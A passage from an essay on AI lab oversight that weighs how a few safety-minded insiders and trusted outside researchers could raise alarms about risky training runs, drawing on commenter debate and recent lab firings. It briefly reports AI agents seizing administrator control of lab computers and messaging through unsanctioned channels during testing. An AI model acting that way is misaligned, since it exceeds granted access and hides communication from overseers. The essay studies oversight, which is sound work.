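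Shlegeris still thinks ten such people could substantially reduce the danger. Many more people would share their worries outside the company than inside it, and these outsiders could do much of the research in advance and hand it over. If one careless company were far ahead, he thinks more responsible competitors should also consider doing safety research that company could adopt. The informal tie would then be between people of similar rank who already agree, so nobody would have to persuade a reluctant executive. In terms of the four steps, the ten can act on the advice themselves if it concerns something small enough for them to control, but they couldn't stop a training run.

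One commenter on the post, identified in the replies as Rohin, objected that there were "approximately zero useful things" to do that wouldn't make anyone's job harder, since even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. He drew on his experience at Google, and another commenter thought he was generalising too much from a company with unusually complicated systems. Rohin accepted that the ten might be able to check afterwards what internal models had done, which would disturb fewer people.

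Readers also doubted that the ten would have about 3% of the company's computing power, as Shlegeris imagined. One commenter found it implausible that a careless company in a hurry would devote so much of it to a subject it didn't care about. Rohin guessed closer to 0.3%, though he thought even that would be enough for useful work. He also objected that Shlegeris had assumed a well-chosen team, whereas ten safety researchers picked at random would probably achieve little. A reply conceded that at least some of the ten would need political skills that are unusual in the field.

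One commenter suggested that the company might keep its teams apart, or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because such people cause trouble. Once AI did most of the work, the company's leaders might also run the most important project with a tiny trusted group. The ten would still have their jobs and their friends outside, but they would know nothing about the model that mattered. Another commenter replied that companies of more than a thousand people already have poor internal communication without anyone planning it.

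OpenAI's firings in October fit these objections well, since Balesni and Korbak were better connected than most of Shlegeris's hypothetical ten would be. But before they lost their jobs, they had helped outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. In a 2026 comment on the idea, Schoen recommends that the ten focus on work that the teams building more capable models wouldn't do anyway. Outsiders who want to help them could use the same rule.

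### What friends could agree in advance

A researcher and a lab leader could settle several things in advance without signing a contract. The simplest is who to call. The researcher should have the number of an executive who can stop a run at night, and of at least one person who doesn't report to that executive, such as a director. She should also have a second contact on the technical staff, since METR's contact lost his job within weeks of its report. The July investigation and research on finance both provide reasonable evidence that knowing people beforehand saves time. No public case shows that an agreed list of phone numbers changed a lab's decision.

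A lab leader and an outside researcher could also agree on what would trigger a call. The leader might promise to call her whenever agents gain administrator control of the lab's computers or exchange messages through a channel nobody gave them. If OpenAI's leader had made such a promise, he could have called an outsider after the alarm on 27 June, more than three weeks before the company discovered its role in the attack. This is speculation, and the outsider might have agreed with the staff who let the test continue. The trigger would also need to be fairly narrow, because OpenAI has lost control of its agents so often during testing that a chief executive who had to call each time would soon stop doing it.

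There is little evidence that private triggers work. METR's published list of questions probably saved time in July, but it set out what to investigate and didn't oblige OpenAI to call anyone. Anthropic rewrote its public thresholds when they became inconvenient. An understanding between two friends would be even easier to reinterpret, especially for a leader under pressure who sincerely believed this case was different.

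The last thing to discuss is what the researcher would say in public if the leader ignored her. Public pressure has the best record of the three because it made OpenAI change its exit agreements, but the journalist in that case had documents. Cotra thinks an effective warning about an intelligence explosion would have to start a society-wide conversation in which even well-known sceptics could examine the data and change their minds. She compared it to the weeks of argument that followed Joe Biden's poor debate performance in 2024. A training decision due in hours would be made long before such a conversation had run its course, so the prospect of publicity would have to influence the leader in advance.

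The researcher and the lab leader could agree that she may always say whether the lab consulted her and whether she supported its decision, while keeping the technical details secret. Transluce has this right in writing at OpenAI, but its work hasn't begun, and there is no known case of an informal version. A leader might also respond to the suggestion by confiding in a more discreet friend instead.

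Informal ties don't help if employees don't know whether they are allowed to use them. The three fired researchers wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies on outside contact during the Hugging Face investigation. They have asked the company to clarify how staff may work with external safety organisations. A lab could do that on its own, without giving outsiders any new rights. It could list the apps staff may use, the subjects they may discuss and the people they may call in an emergency without asking permission first.
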